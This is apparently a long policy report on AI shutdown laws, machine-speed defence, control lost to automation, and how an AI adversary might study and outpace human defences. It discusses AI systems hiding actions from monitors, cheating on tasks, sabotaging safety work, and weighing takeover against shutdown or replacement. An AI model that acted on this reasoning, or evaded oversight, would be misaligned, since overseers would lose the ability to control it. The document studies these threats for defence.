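The Kill Switch Act defines an incident broadly, so officials could sometimes act before any harm, even though the Act's condition seems to rule out acting on a warning. For example, they could respond when a system conceals its actions from a monitor. The definition also includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this covers a coding assistant that cheats on a task, although any order must be proportionate. The FRONTIER Act's condition suits a fast threat better because officials can issue an order before a disaster, but they must predict one that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

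A fine of $20 million a day would be severe for the smallest company covered by the Kill Switch Act. Such a company has $500 million a year in revenue from AI, so the fine would be about 15 times its daily revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the fine would be about 15 per cent of daily revenue, which its managers might accept for a few days while they argued. The prison sentences in the FRONTIER Act would probably deter them more.

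The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could then no longer use an export law on those grounds. This would protect companies from arbitrary shutdowns, but if the Secretary misjudged a threat, nobody else in the executive branch could act in time.

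Neither bill has become law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### California's recommendations

On 18 November 2026, Newsom published recommendations that go well beyond SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

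Such a cap addresses rapid increases in capability during which nothing visibly goes wrong, the threat against which shutdown orders are least useful. It would also lengthen the doubling time in the buffer formula, giving every other safeguard more time.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. The legislature could make it take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

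The FRONTIER Act could undo part of this work, because it would bar states from imposing their own rules on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, notes that the sponsor lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law among the laws it would override. The federal government would have 180 days to set up its own reporting channel, so companies could have no regulator to report to for up to six months. A state power to order shutdowns might survive, since the bill does not list it among the forbidden subjects.

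### When developers reach a threshold and change it

People who set a threshold years ahead may not want to honour it later. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk in its safety framework. It also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The following month, shortly before applying its stricter safeguards for the first time, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders.

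In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were not ready. The company argued that if a careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the least careful developers set the pace. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the change. The argument has some force, since one company's pause would do little to delay dangerous AI if several others were close behind. But Anthropic could have foreseen this competition just as well when it made the commitment in 2023, and a commitment that gives way to competition offers no protection when people most need it.

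Michael Dickens makes a broader criticism in *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* (2025). He suggests asking what conditions people would have set several years ago, then acting as if they had set them. Someone in 2020 might have promised to halt development if a model could pass for a human in conversation or deceived its developers in a test. Models have since done both, and development has continued.

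One reply is that people have learned from these events. A model that could pass for a human turned out to be much less dangerous than many had expected, and keeping the old threshold would have required large sacrifices for little added safety. Karnofsky always described the early tripwires as educated guesses that developers should refine. But it is hard to tell an honest correction from an excuse, particularly when the company making the correction is the one that would have to pause.

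Legislation can bind competitors at the same time and take the decision away from the company, though it cannot bind developers in other countries. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies could still rewrite their safety policies if they published their reasons within 30 days, but a regulator would set the minimum requirements. One flaw in the bill is that the regulator could raise but not lower the computing-power threshold at which the law covers a model. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by having officials update its definitions every year.

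### Models that people have already downloaded

A shutdown order works best on a model that runs only on its developer's computers. Some companies publish their models' weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run a copy. The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer AI as a service, so it would not cover copies on other people's machines.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. The order binds the developer and anyone who knows of it and works with the developer to break it. It would probably not bind someone who downloaded the weights months earlier and has no connection with the developer, and someone abroad could ignore it.

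The order therefore has to come before the weights are public. Karnofsky's if-then commitment addresses this by requiring secure storage among other safeguards, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary block a release. Once a dangerous model is released, officials could still ask cloud companies to cut off customers who run it, but they would have no list of the privately owned machines that hold copies. If 10,000 people had downloaded the model and 99 per cent deleted it on request, 100 copies would remain, and their owners could make more.

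## Whether defending at machine speed means handing defence to AI systems

If a hundred copies of a dangerous model survive on private machines, their owners can ignore any shutdown order, and the people they attack will have to defend themselves. Many will want AI systems to do the defending, since nobody can approve a thousand countermeasures in a night. This leads to a dilemma:

1. An AI attacker acts faster than people can approve responses.
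2. A defender who waits for approval loses.
3. Defenders must therefore let machines act without approval.
4. People who let machines act without approval have given up the control they meant to protect.

If all four claims hold, people lose control either to the attacker or to their own defences.

The claim about the attacker's speed is true of single steps but mostly false of whole attacks, at least at the pace seen in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to take over the AI Security Institute's simulated network. An engineer who takes ten minutes to approve a response could approve 92 of them, one after another, in that time. At Hugging Face, the intruders had 58 hours, and most of that time passed before anyone recognised the break-in. But if a later model could take over such a network in five minutes, it would finish before the engineer could approve a single response.

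A defender who waits does not always lose, because some defences need no decision during the attack. A bank can hold every transfer above $1 million for a day, until an employee confirms it by telephone. An intruder with a stolen password then has to wait for a human, which slows the attack. Such barriers also delay honest customers, and they protect only against actions that someone thought to slow down.

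### Weapons that fire without approval

Armed forces have faced the same dilemma for decades. A human is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot fire until that person approves each shot, and "on the loop" if the weapon fires by itself while the person watches and can stop it.

Phalanx, a gun that US Navy ships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles, can work with a human on the loop. In automatic mode, its radar finds a target, its computer checks whether the target is moving like a threat, and the gun fires about 75 rounds a second. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers the last two kilometres in about seven seconds, too little time for anyone to approve each burst. The crew chooses when to switch the mode on, but mistakes still happen. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing the practice target, though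 both crew members ejected safely.

Aegis, which connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles, lets crews either approve each shot or write rules beforehand for targets the system may engage by itself.

A human in the loop can still make a bad decision. In July 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. The main display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings under pressure. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, uses the case to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to errors that appear to be the crew's own.

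### The Patriot batteries of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft from the ground, targeted friendly aircraft. In March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later, according to SpaceNews, another battery locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired back at the battery's radar. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

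The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the invasion of Iraq hit friendly aircraft. That matches two friendly aircraft out of eleven targets, if the other nine were Iraqi missiles.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, still called the Patriot a "substantial success" against missiles. But according to MIT Technology Review, the board also found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the Army had expected heavy missile attacks, which would leave little time to question each target.

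Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile on only one sortie in 20,000 would make that error about twice. A setting suited to a mass attack was therefore dangerous in this war.

The crew that shot down the Tornado could have overruled the machine, but they had only about a minute, and the display classified the aircraft as a missile heading for their radar. In the F/A-18's case, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, recounts in his 2018 book *Army of None* that a commander saw a false missile track and ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, and people did not realise that readying the launchers was enough to make it fire.

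Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16* reports that commanders then banned the fully automatic mode. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the Army laboratory's team went further, recommending that the automation be rethought to give operators effective control and that the Army build more expert crews.

Patriot operators find it hard to maintain their expertise. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) compare them to air traffic controllers and nuclear plant staff, who keep watch for long periods and then have to respond quickly and precisely. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after 2003, traces the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Misidentification has continued. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after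 mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

These cases suggest that control does not depend on approving each action. A crew using a Phalanx in automatic mode approves no shots but keeps considerable control, because the gun has a short range and the crew can leave it off until a threat is likely. The Patriot crew could have stopped the shot at the Tornado, but had too little time and information to make that decision well.

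### Flash war

When two automated forces face each other, each can escalate in response to the other. Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crash of 2010. In Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers regulators use in markets. Rivals also keep their military software secret, so neither side can test beforehand how the two systems will interact. Scharre repeated the argument in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, adding that each side has to go faster to keep up with the other.

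The danger depends on how strongly each side replies:

strength after *n* replies = strength of the first attack × (reply ratio)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose each reply is 10 per cent stronger than the attack it answers. After 73 replies, the attacks are about 1,000 times as strong as the first. This takes about ten weeks if people spend a day on each reply, which gives leaders many chances to stop, but 73 seconds if machines reply every second.

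If each reply is 0.9 times as strong as the attack it answers, the exchange dies away, and it does so sooner at machine speed. A rule that automatic replies must be weaker than the attack could therefore prevent a flash war, but only if neither side overestimates attacks by too much. If both sides overestimate every attack by 20 per cent and reply at 90 per cent of their estimate, each reply is 1.08 times as strong as the actual attack, and the exchange grows.

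Real forces would reach physical limits long before a thousandfold increase, because they have a fixed number of missiles and ships take days to arrive. Scharre's argument therefore applies best to cyberattacks and short-range missile exchanges. Scharre bases this warning on an analogy with markets, since no war has yet started this way, but governments cannot safely wait for an example.

### Automated cyber defence

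Instead of returning fire, defenders of computer networks can remove the flaws that attackers use. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tested how much of this work machines could do alone. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code for planted flaws and wrote patches without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results, corrected after the organisers found that they had planted 63 flaws, not 70.

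| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real, unplanted flaws found | 18 |
| Real flaws patched | 11 |
| Average time to submit a patch | 45 minutes |
| Average cost per task | About $152 |

At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found only 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent. CyberScoop reports that in the final they patched 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java programs but none of the six in C, the language of much basic infrastructure software.

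DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the $152 cost is for any successful task, such as proving that a flaw exists, and that the teams spent $359,000 altogether. That is about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they patched, which is still cheap for critical software. The teams found another 83 flaws in a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

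Once a patch is written, somebody still has to install it without breaking anything. In November 2026, outages struck Microsoft, several large American banks, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

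Defenders apparently caused some of the damage themselves. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches for flaws that AI had discovered. This evidence is second-hand, but Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance also told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

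Even a small failure rate can be serious when there are many patches. Suppose a bank installs 500 patches a month, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing an outage. The chance of at least one outage is over 99 per cent. If testing cuts the risk per patch to 0.1 per cent, the monthly chance falls to 39 per cent. But testing also leaves flaws unpatched for longer. Steinhauer compares patching to closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse.

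Faster patching may not be enough. In a thread that Rajan Menon reposted, the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth put the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that attackers start, on average, a week before a fix exists. Perlroth gave no source for the figure, and a few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for months could pull the average down. If the figure is roughly right, a bank that installed every patch instantly would still be exposed to many attacks and would need to limit what an intruder could do once inside.

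The November outages weaken the case for removing people from the process. AI had already sped up the discovery of flaws, and the trouble came later, when staff had to work out what else a fix might break. An AI system might eventually do that testing too, but one that only installed patches faster would have caused more outages.

### Defensive AI and control given away by degrees

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. In 2025 he criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity, because in it the attacker's abilities grow enormously while everyone else's defences barely improve. He would rather spread defensive tools widely than rely on one powerful system, whose failure would leave everyone exposed.

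Joe Carlsmith, in the 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, wants to use large amounts of AI labour on security, monitoring and safety research. He describes a "sweet spot", a period in which AI systems are capable enough to help greatly but not yet able to overpower people. He recognises that the systems might sabotage the work and that the period might be too short to use.

The biggest difference between an AI defender and Phalanx is the risk of sabotage, because a gun can malfunction but cannot pursue a goal of its own. A system that protects a country's networks may need the power to inspect and disconnect any of them, and that power would also help a hostile AI system. Hugging Face's investigators found an AI model very useful in July 2026, but they used it to analyse records, which required far less power.

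Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view in *Who Can Say No?*. They argue that organisations give control away through their own decisions, "one delegation at a time". They define control as the effective capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the action in time to change the outcome.

Suppose a company's security AI at first only recommends actions. Staff approve 99.5 per cent of them, so managers let it act unless someone objects within a minute. A year later they remove the delay, and eventually staff read only a weekly summary. Each change looks reasonable because staff rarely disagreed with the AI. But if the system takes 10,000 actions a year, at that rate staff would have blocked 50 of them. The high approval rate may also mean that staff had stopped checking. An analyst who reviews 2,000 alerts in an eight-hour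 shift has about 14 seconds for each.

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, the ability to stop a system, from institutional control, which requires people with the information, independence and time to decide to stop it. They regard a stop that nobody has used or tested as unproven. A company could test its ability to stop by switching off the defensive AI for a day and having staff run the network without it. If the staff could not manage, the company would have lost the practical ability to stop using the AI, regardless of its rules.

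By this standard, people can let a machine act without approval and still keep control if they set narrow limits, can see what the machine is doing and can manage without the machine. They can also lose control while still approving every action.

### What governments have promised

Governments have mostly promised to keep people involved without explaining how. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

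Those two commitments differ in scope. Firing a Phalanx at a missile is a military decision but hardly a major military action, so the first commitment might forbid its automatic mode while the second would allow it. "Involved" is also vague. It could mean that a person approves each target, or that a person gives one order at the start of an operation and machines carry it out.

China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer still. It says Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, but it does not mention military AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews'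 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The Pentagon's own rules are more precise. A 2012 directive, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It exempts some weapons from a special review by senior officials, including operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The exemption allows for machine-speed defence but limits where and against what the machines may act.

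The United States and China took a more practical step in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Officials could use it to explain that an automated attack was a mistake. But in the example of a reply every second, the attacks would be 1,000 times as strong before most officials had picked up the telephone. The channel would therefore help only if both sides had already limited what their machines could do.

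### Letting machines take only reversible steps

A middle course is to let AI defenders act without human approval only when the action is narrow, limits activity and is easy to undo. A defender might freeze an account, slow outgoing traffic or isolate a server, then call a person. It would not be allowed to delete data, attack another network or give itself new access. An intruder who took over the defender would gain only these limited powers. Two such defenders could cut each other off but not attack each other.

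This arrangement works well for many attacks on computer networks. An automatic freeze that takes effect in ten seconds can give staff hours to investigate, which removes most of the pressure to let machines take more drastic action. But it fails in several situations.

Reversing a defensive step on a computer does not always undo the harm to people who depend on it. Staff can reconnect a hospital's network within an hour, but a patient may have missed urgent treatment by then. The defending AI therefore needs a list of systems that it must never isolate without human approval, but an attacker who learned the list would try to hide in those systems.

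Small restrictions can also cause widespread disruption when many organisations impose them at once. If 5,000 companies use the same defensive tool and it mistakes a cloud provider's routine update for an attack, all of them may disconnect from the provider in the same minute. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The repair was simple, but staff had to make it by hand on many of the machines, and some airlines took days to recover.

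A defender cannot stop every threat by restricting its own systems. Isolating a server does not slow an incoming missile, and a freeze does not recover data that an intruder has already copied. To stop copies of an AI system running on someone else's computers, the defender would have to break into those computers, which is an attack on another network.

The arrangement also needs enough people to review what the machines have done. Suppose an attacker sets off 5,000 freezes a day and staff can review 1,000. After five days, 20,000 accounts are waiting, and clearing them would take another 20 days, so freezes meant to be temporary could last for weeks. If freezes lapse after an hour unless someone confirms them, four out of five end without review, and the attacker can get back in. The company could let the AI system choose which cases people see first, but staff would then be relying on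 the system to judge when they were needed.

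## Whether slow coordination still counts as a human advantage

An automatic freeze can stop an intruder in ten seconds because people agreed months earlier on when it should apply. People who argue that humans coordinate too slowly to counter fast AI adversaries often confuse the time a group needs to make a decision with the time it needs to act together once it has decided.

Coordination as an event means reaching a new agreement, for example through a vote or a treaty conference, and it helps only if it finishes within the warning window. Stored coordination is what earlier agreements left behind, such as trained staff, emergency powers, contracts, financial reserves and installed defences. People can use it without a new agreement, so the years spent building it don't slow the response.

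### What the comparison with animals supports

Most of the coordination behind human dominance over animals is stored in what earlier generations passed down. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success more to knowledge built up over generations than to individual cleverness. He cites an experiment in which apes and two-year-old children scored about equally on tests of space, quantity and cause, but the children did far better on tests of learning from others.

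Henrich also describes how the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior in 1861 while eating plenty of nardoo, a fern. The local Yandruwandha people ate it safely because their way of preparing it removed most of a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills were intelligent and desperate, but they did not work out the method in the weeks they had. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha fed him.

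Knowing how to prepare nardoo safely saved King without anyone having to coordinate quickly, so slow parliaments do not remove the human advantage. But the nardoo plant could not change its poison in response. Animals can adapt, though mostly over many generations, while hunters can teach one another a new technique in a season. The moa, giant flightless birds of New Zealand, died out within about two centuries of the first settlers' arrival.

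Humans beat other animals partly because they learned faster, but they might learn more slowly than an AI system that could change its methods in an afternoon. So although the comparison with animals is good evidence that stored coordination is powerful, it gives little reason to expect that advantage to hold against a faster learner.

### The WannaCry worm

On Friday 12 May 2017, a self-spreading program called WannaCry locked files on computers around the world and demanded payment. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, stopped it that afternoon during a week off. Before locking any files, the program tried to contact an unregistered web address. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) recounts how he noticed this and registered the address. WannaCry quit if it got a response, so new infections no longer locked files.

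The table combines his account with the start time in Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack* and the health service's record in the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017).

| British time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:44 a.m. | The attack begins |
| 1:06 p.m. | The emergency team at NHS England, which oversees the health service, gets its first report |
| About 2:30 p.m. | Hutchins comes home from lunch and sees that hospitals across the country are affected |
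| Between 3 and 4:03 p.m. | Hutchins registers the address |
| 4 p.m. | NHS England declares a major incident |
| After 6:30 p.m. | Hutchins confirms that the registration stopped the attack |
| 6:45 p.m. | Officials decide that NHS England will lead the response |

The time of the registration is uncertain. *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino* (2017) puts the discovery of the address at about 3 p.m. British time, while Wikipedia says the attack ended at 4:03. The National Audit Office says "evening", which is probably when researchers understood what had happened.

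Hutchins could act quickly because registering such addresses was routine. He had registered several thousand in the previous year to count infected computers and warn their owners. A government-run network for sharing threat reports alerted him, and another researcher sent him a copy of the program. He needed nobody's permission, and he acted before he understood the program. An employee told him, wrongly, that the registration had caused the encryption. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that the practice was so common that someone was bound to register the address.

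The health service had prepared less. It had a plan for cyberattacks but had never tested it locally, so hospitals reported the attack to different bodies, including the police. Officials settled who was in charge about three hours after Hutchins had stopped the program. The fix Microsoft had issued eight weeks earlier, in March, would have been an even better defence. The service's IT body sent two alerts about it but could not force hospitals to act. All the infected NHS organisations were running Windows systems that lacked the fix or were too old to receive it.

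The opponents adapted, but badly. Unknown attackers flooded the registered address with traffic to knock it offline, but its operators kept it running. Hutchins suspected hackers other than WannaCry's creators, according to IBTimes UK's *What are the WannaCry hackers doing now?*. Bizcommunity's *Evolution of the ransomware* reports that a variant with a different address began to spread about a day and a half after the registration. In *WannaCry — New Variants Detected!*, the researcher msuiche describes registering a variant's new address the same day, and Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports a further registration on 15 May. Someone also released a version that did not check any address, but it did not appear to spread, possibly because of a bug.

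A competent opponent could have removed the check and released a working version within hours. *WannaCry* (2017), published by Hutchins's employer, Kryptos Logic, says that anyone could have done so. The fast response therefore depended on a mistake by the attackers, whereas Microsoft's fix closed the flaw regardless of which address the program checked.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank that served technology start-ups, announced a $1.8 billion loss on Wednesday 8 March 2023. The next day, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours, according to California's bank regulator, DFPI (2023). These requests amounted to nearly a quarter of all deposits and averaged nearly $1.5 million a second. The bank expected requests for another $100 billion on Friday, and California closed it that morning.

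Officials feared that customers would empty other banks on Monday. Government insurance covered only $250,000 per depositor, and many businesses kept their payroll money in larger accounts. On Saturday, staff at the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) began preparing a case for covering deposits in full. By Sunday evening, both boards had voted unanimously for the plan, the Treasury Secretary had approved it after consulting the President, and the agencies had publicly promised depositors all their money from Monday. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023) reproduces the announcement. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the decision took "essentially over 2 days".

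Regulators could move this fast because Congress had written the power into a 1991 law. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) explains that the FDIC must choose the cheapest way to close a failed bank unless two-thirds of the FDIC board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board and the Treasury Secretary agree that doing so would endanger the financial system. The FDIC also had a reserve fund to draw on and a rule for refilling it by charging other banks. The weekend gave officials two days when most banks were closed, whereas they might have had one night if the run had come on a Monday.

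The response came too late for SVB, though more preparation might have given the bank more time. Barr (2025), in *Managing Financial Crises*, recalls that SVB had arranged in advance to borrow against only about $5 billion of assets, while its uninsured deposits exceeded $150 billion. Federal Reserve staff worked through Thursday night to arrange more borrowing. The lending facility had existed for decades, but SVB had not done the paperwork needed to use it within hours. Over the following year, banks pledged more than $1 trillion in additional assets.

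The guarantee also cost the FDIC an estimated $16.7 billion, which it recovered from other banks. The Congressional Research Service notes that those banks might have withstood the pressure without the guarantee. ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2025) reports that auditors concluded the decision likely prevented further instability.

Nobody in this case was trying to defeat the regulators. Depositors wanted their money and had no reason to run once it was guaranteed. Their own quick coordination had also caused the crisis. Barr (2023) told the Senate in *Bank Oversight* that venture capital firms and other ties connected the depositors, who "essentially acted together". An adversary might be able to start such a run with forged messages, and depositors would then continue it themselves.

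### An adversary that studies the defences

An intelligent AI adversary would be a harder test of coordination prepared in advance than the WannaCry attackers or Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were. People write down most of their preparations, so the adversary could read the emergency laws and contact lists long before it acted.

An AI adversary could also time its attack for when the government responds slowly. Suppose a response takes 10 hours on weekdays and 40 at weekends, and the warning window is 24 hours. Defenders would stop five in seven attacks if they came on random days, but none if the adversary always struck on a Saturday. Planners who rely on their average response time will therefore overestimate how safe they are.

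Dividing the people who must act may take little effort. To block the SVB guarantee, an adversary would have needed to convince just over a third of either board that the danger was a hoax. Criminals already use impersonation routinely. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) describes Emotet, malware that had infected 1.6 million computers by January 2021. Later versions looked for emails that a victim had not answered and replied in the victim's name. During the WannaCry attack, hospital staff who had lost their email coordinated through WhatsApp on their own phones. That worked well, but an impostor in such a group could have sent staff false instructions.

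Hutchins answers that some installed defences work at any speed. If a computer keeps its passwords where an intruder cannot reach them, the intruder cannot get them by thinking faster. He also doubted in September 2026 that AI attackers were much of a threat, partly because an earlier model had taken over a deliberately weak test network in only three of ten attempts. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) had already argued that AI agents rivalled elite human hackers, and the December tests support that view. GPT-6.2 Astra beat a well-secured network in every run, though the defences typically delayed it by about 15 hours. Against such a capable attacker, an installed defence may only delay the attack, and people or other systems have to respond in that time.

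### What the adversary still has to overcome

An attacker needs only one way into a network, but it usually has to take many steps afterwards without setting off an alarm. The weak test network that Hutchins mentions required 32 steps. If each step had an independent 5 per cent chance of alerting someone, defenders would notice 81 per cent of complete attacks. An adversary that had studied the alarms and cut the chance to 1 per cent would still set one off in 28 per cent of complete attacks.

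These figures assume that the alarms fail independently, so defenders do better with several kinds of alarm from different suppliers, including some kept off the network. Noticing is also only the first step. Hugging Face's staff had warnings, but nobody connected them in time.

An AI system that still needed people to supply its power and parts would have to keep them working while it acted against them, which would give them a chance to refuse. This protects people only if they realise they are supplying it and the system is not indifferent to its own survival.

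Uncertainty can deter an adversary that has something to lose. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, carrying on as normal at 40 and being shut down after a failed attempt at 0. On average, it gains by attacking only if its chance of success exceeds 40 per cent. It can rehearse against a copy of a computer network but not against a whole society, so it may never be confident of reaching that figure. Defenders can add to its doubt by changing procedures without notice and keeping some secret, though outsiders cannot then check those procedures for mistakes. If the system expects its developer to replace it soon, the threshold falls almost to zero, because carrying on as normal is worth little to it.

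### How the length of the window changes what is useful

| Warning window | What people can still do | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Negotiate treaties, pass laws, build institutions | The 1991 banking law |
| Months | Install known defences, rehearse plans, amend existing rules | The eight weeks between Microsoft's fix and WannaCry |
| Days | Use existing powers and reserves, or pass an emergency law if nearly everyone agrees | The SVB weekend |
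| Hours | Rely on trained people who need no permission | Hutchins's registration |
| Minutes | Rely on defences that work unattended | SQL Slammer, a 2003 worm that reached almost every vulnerable computer in under ten minutes |

New agreements lose most of their value when the time available to respond shrinks from months to days. Coordination completed in advance can keep its value even when only minutes are available, provided that people have kept it in working order, that they prepared for something close enough to the actual threat, and that the adversary cannot disable it.

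Preparing for the right threat is the hardest of these conditions to meet, and tools with broad uses make it easier. Hutchins's servers were set up to count infections but also stopped an outbreak. In 2008 officials stretched the 1991 banking law, which Congress had meant for failed banks, to support programmes open to healthy ones. Congress closed off that use in 2010, which made the power harder to misuse but also less useful in an unforeseen crisis.
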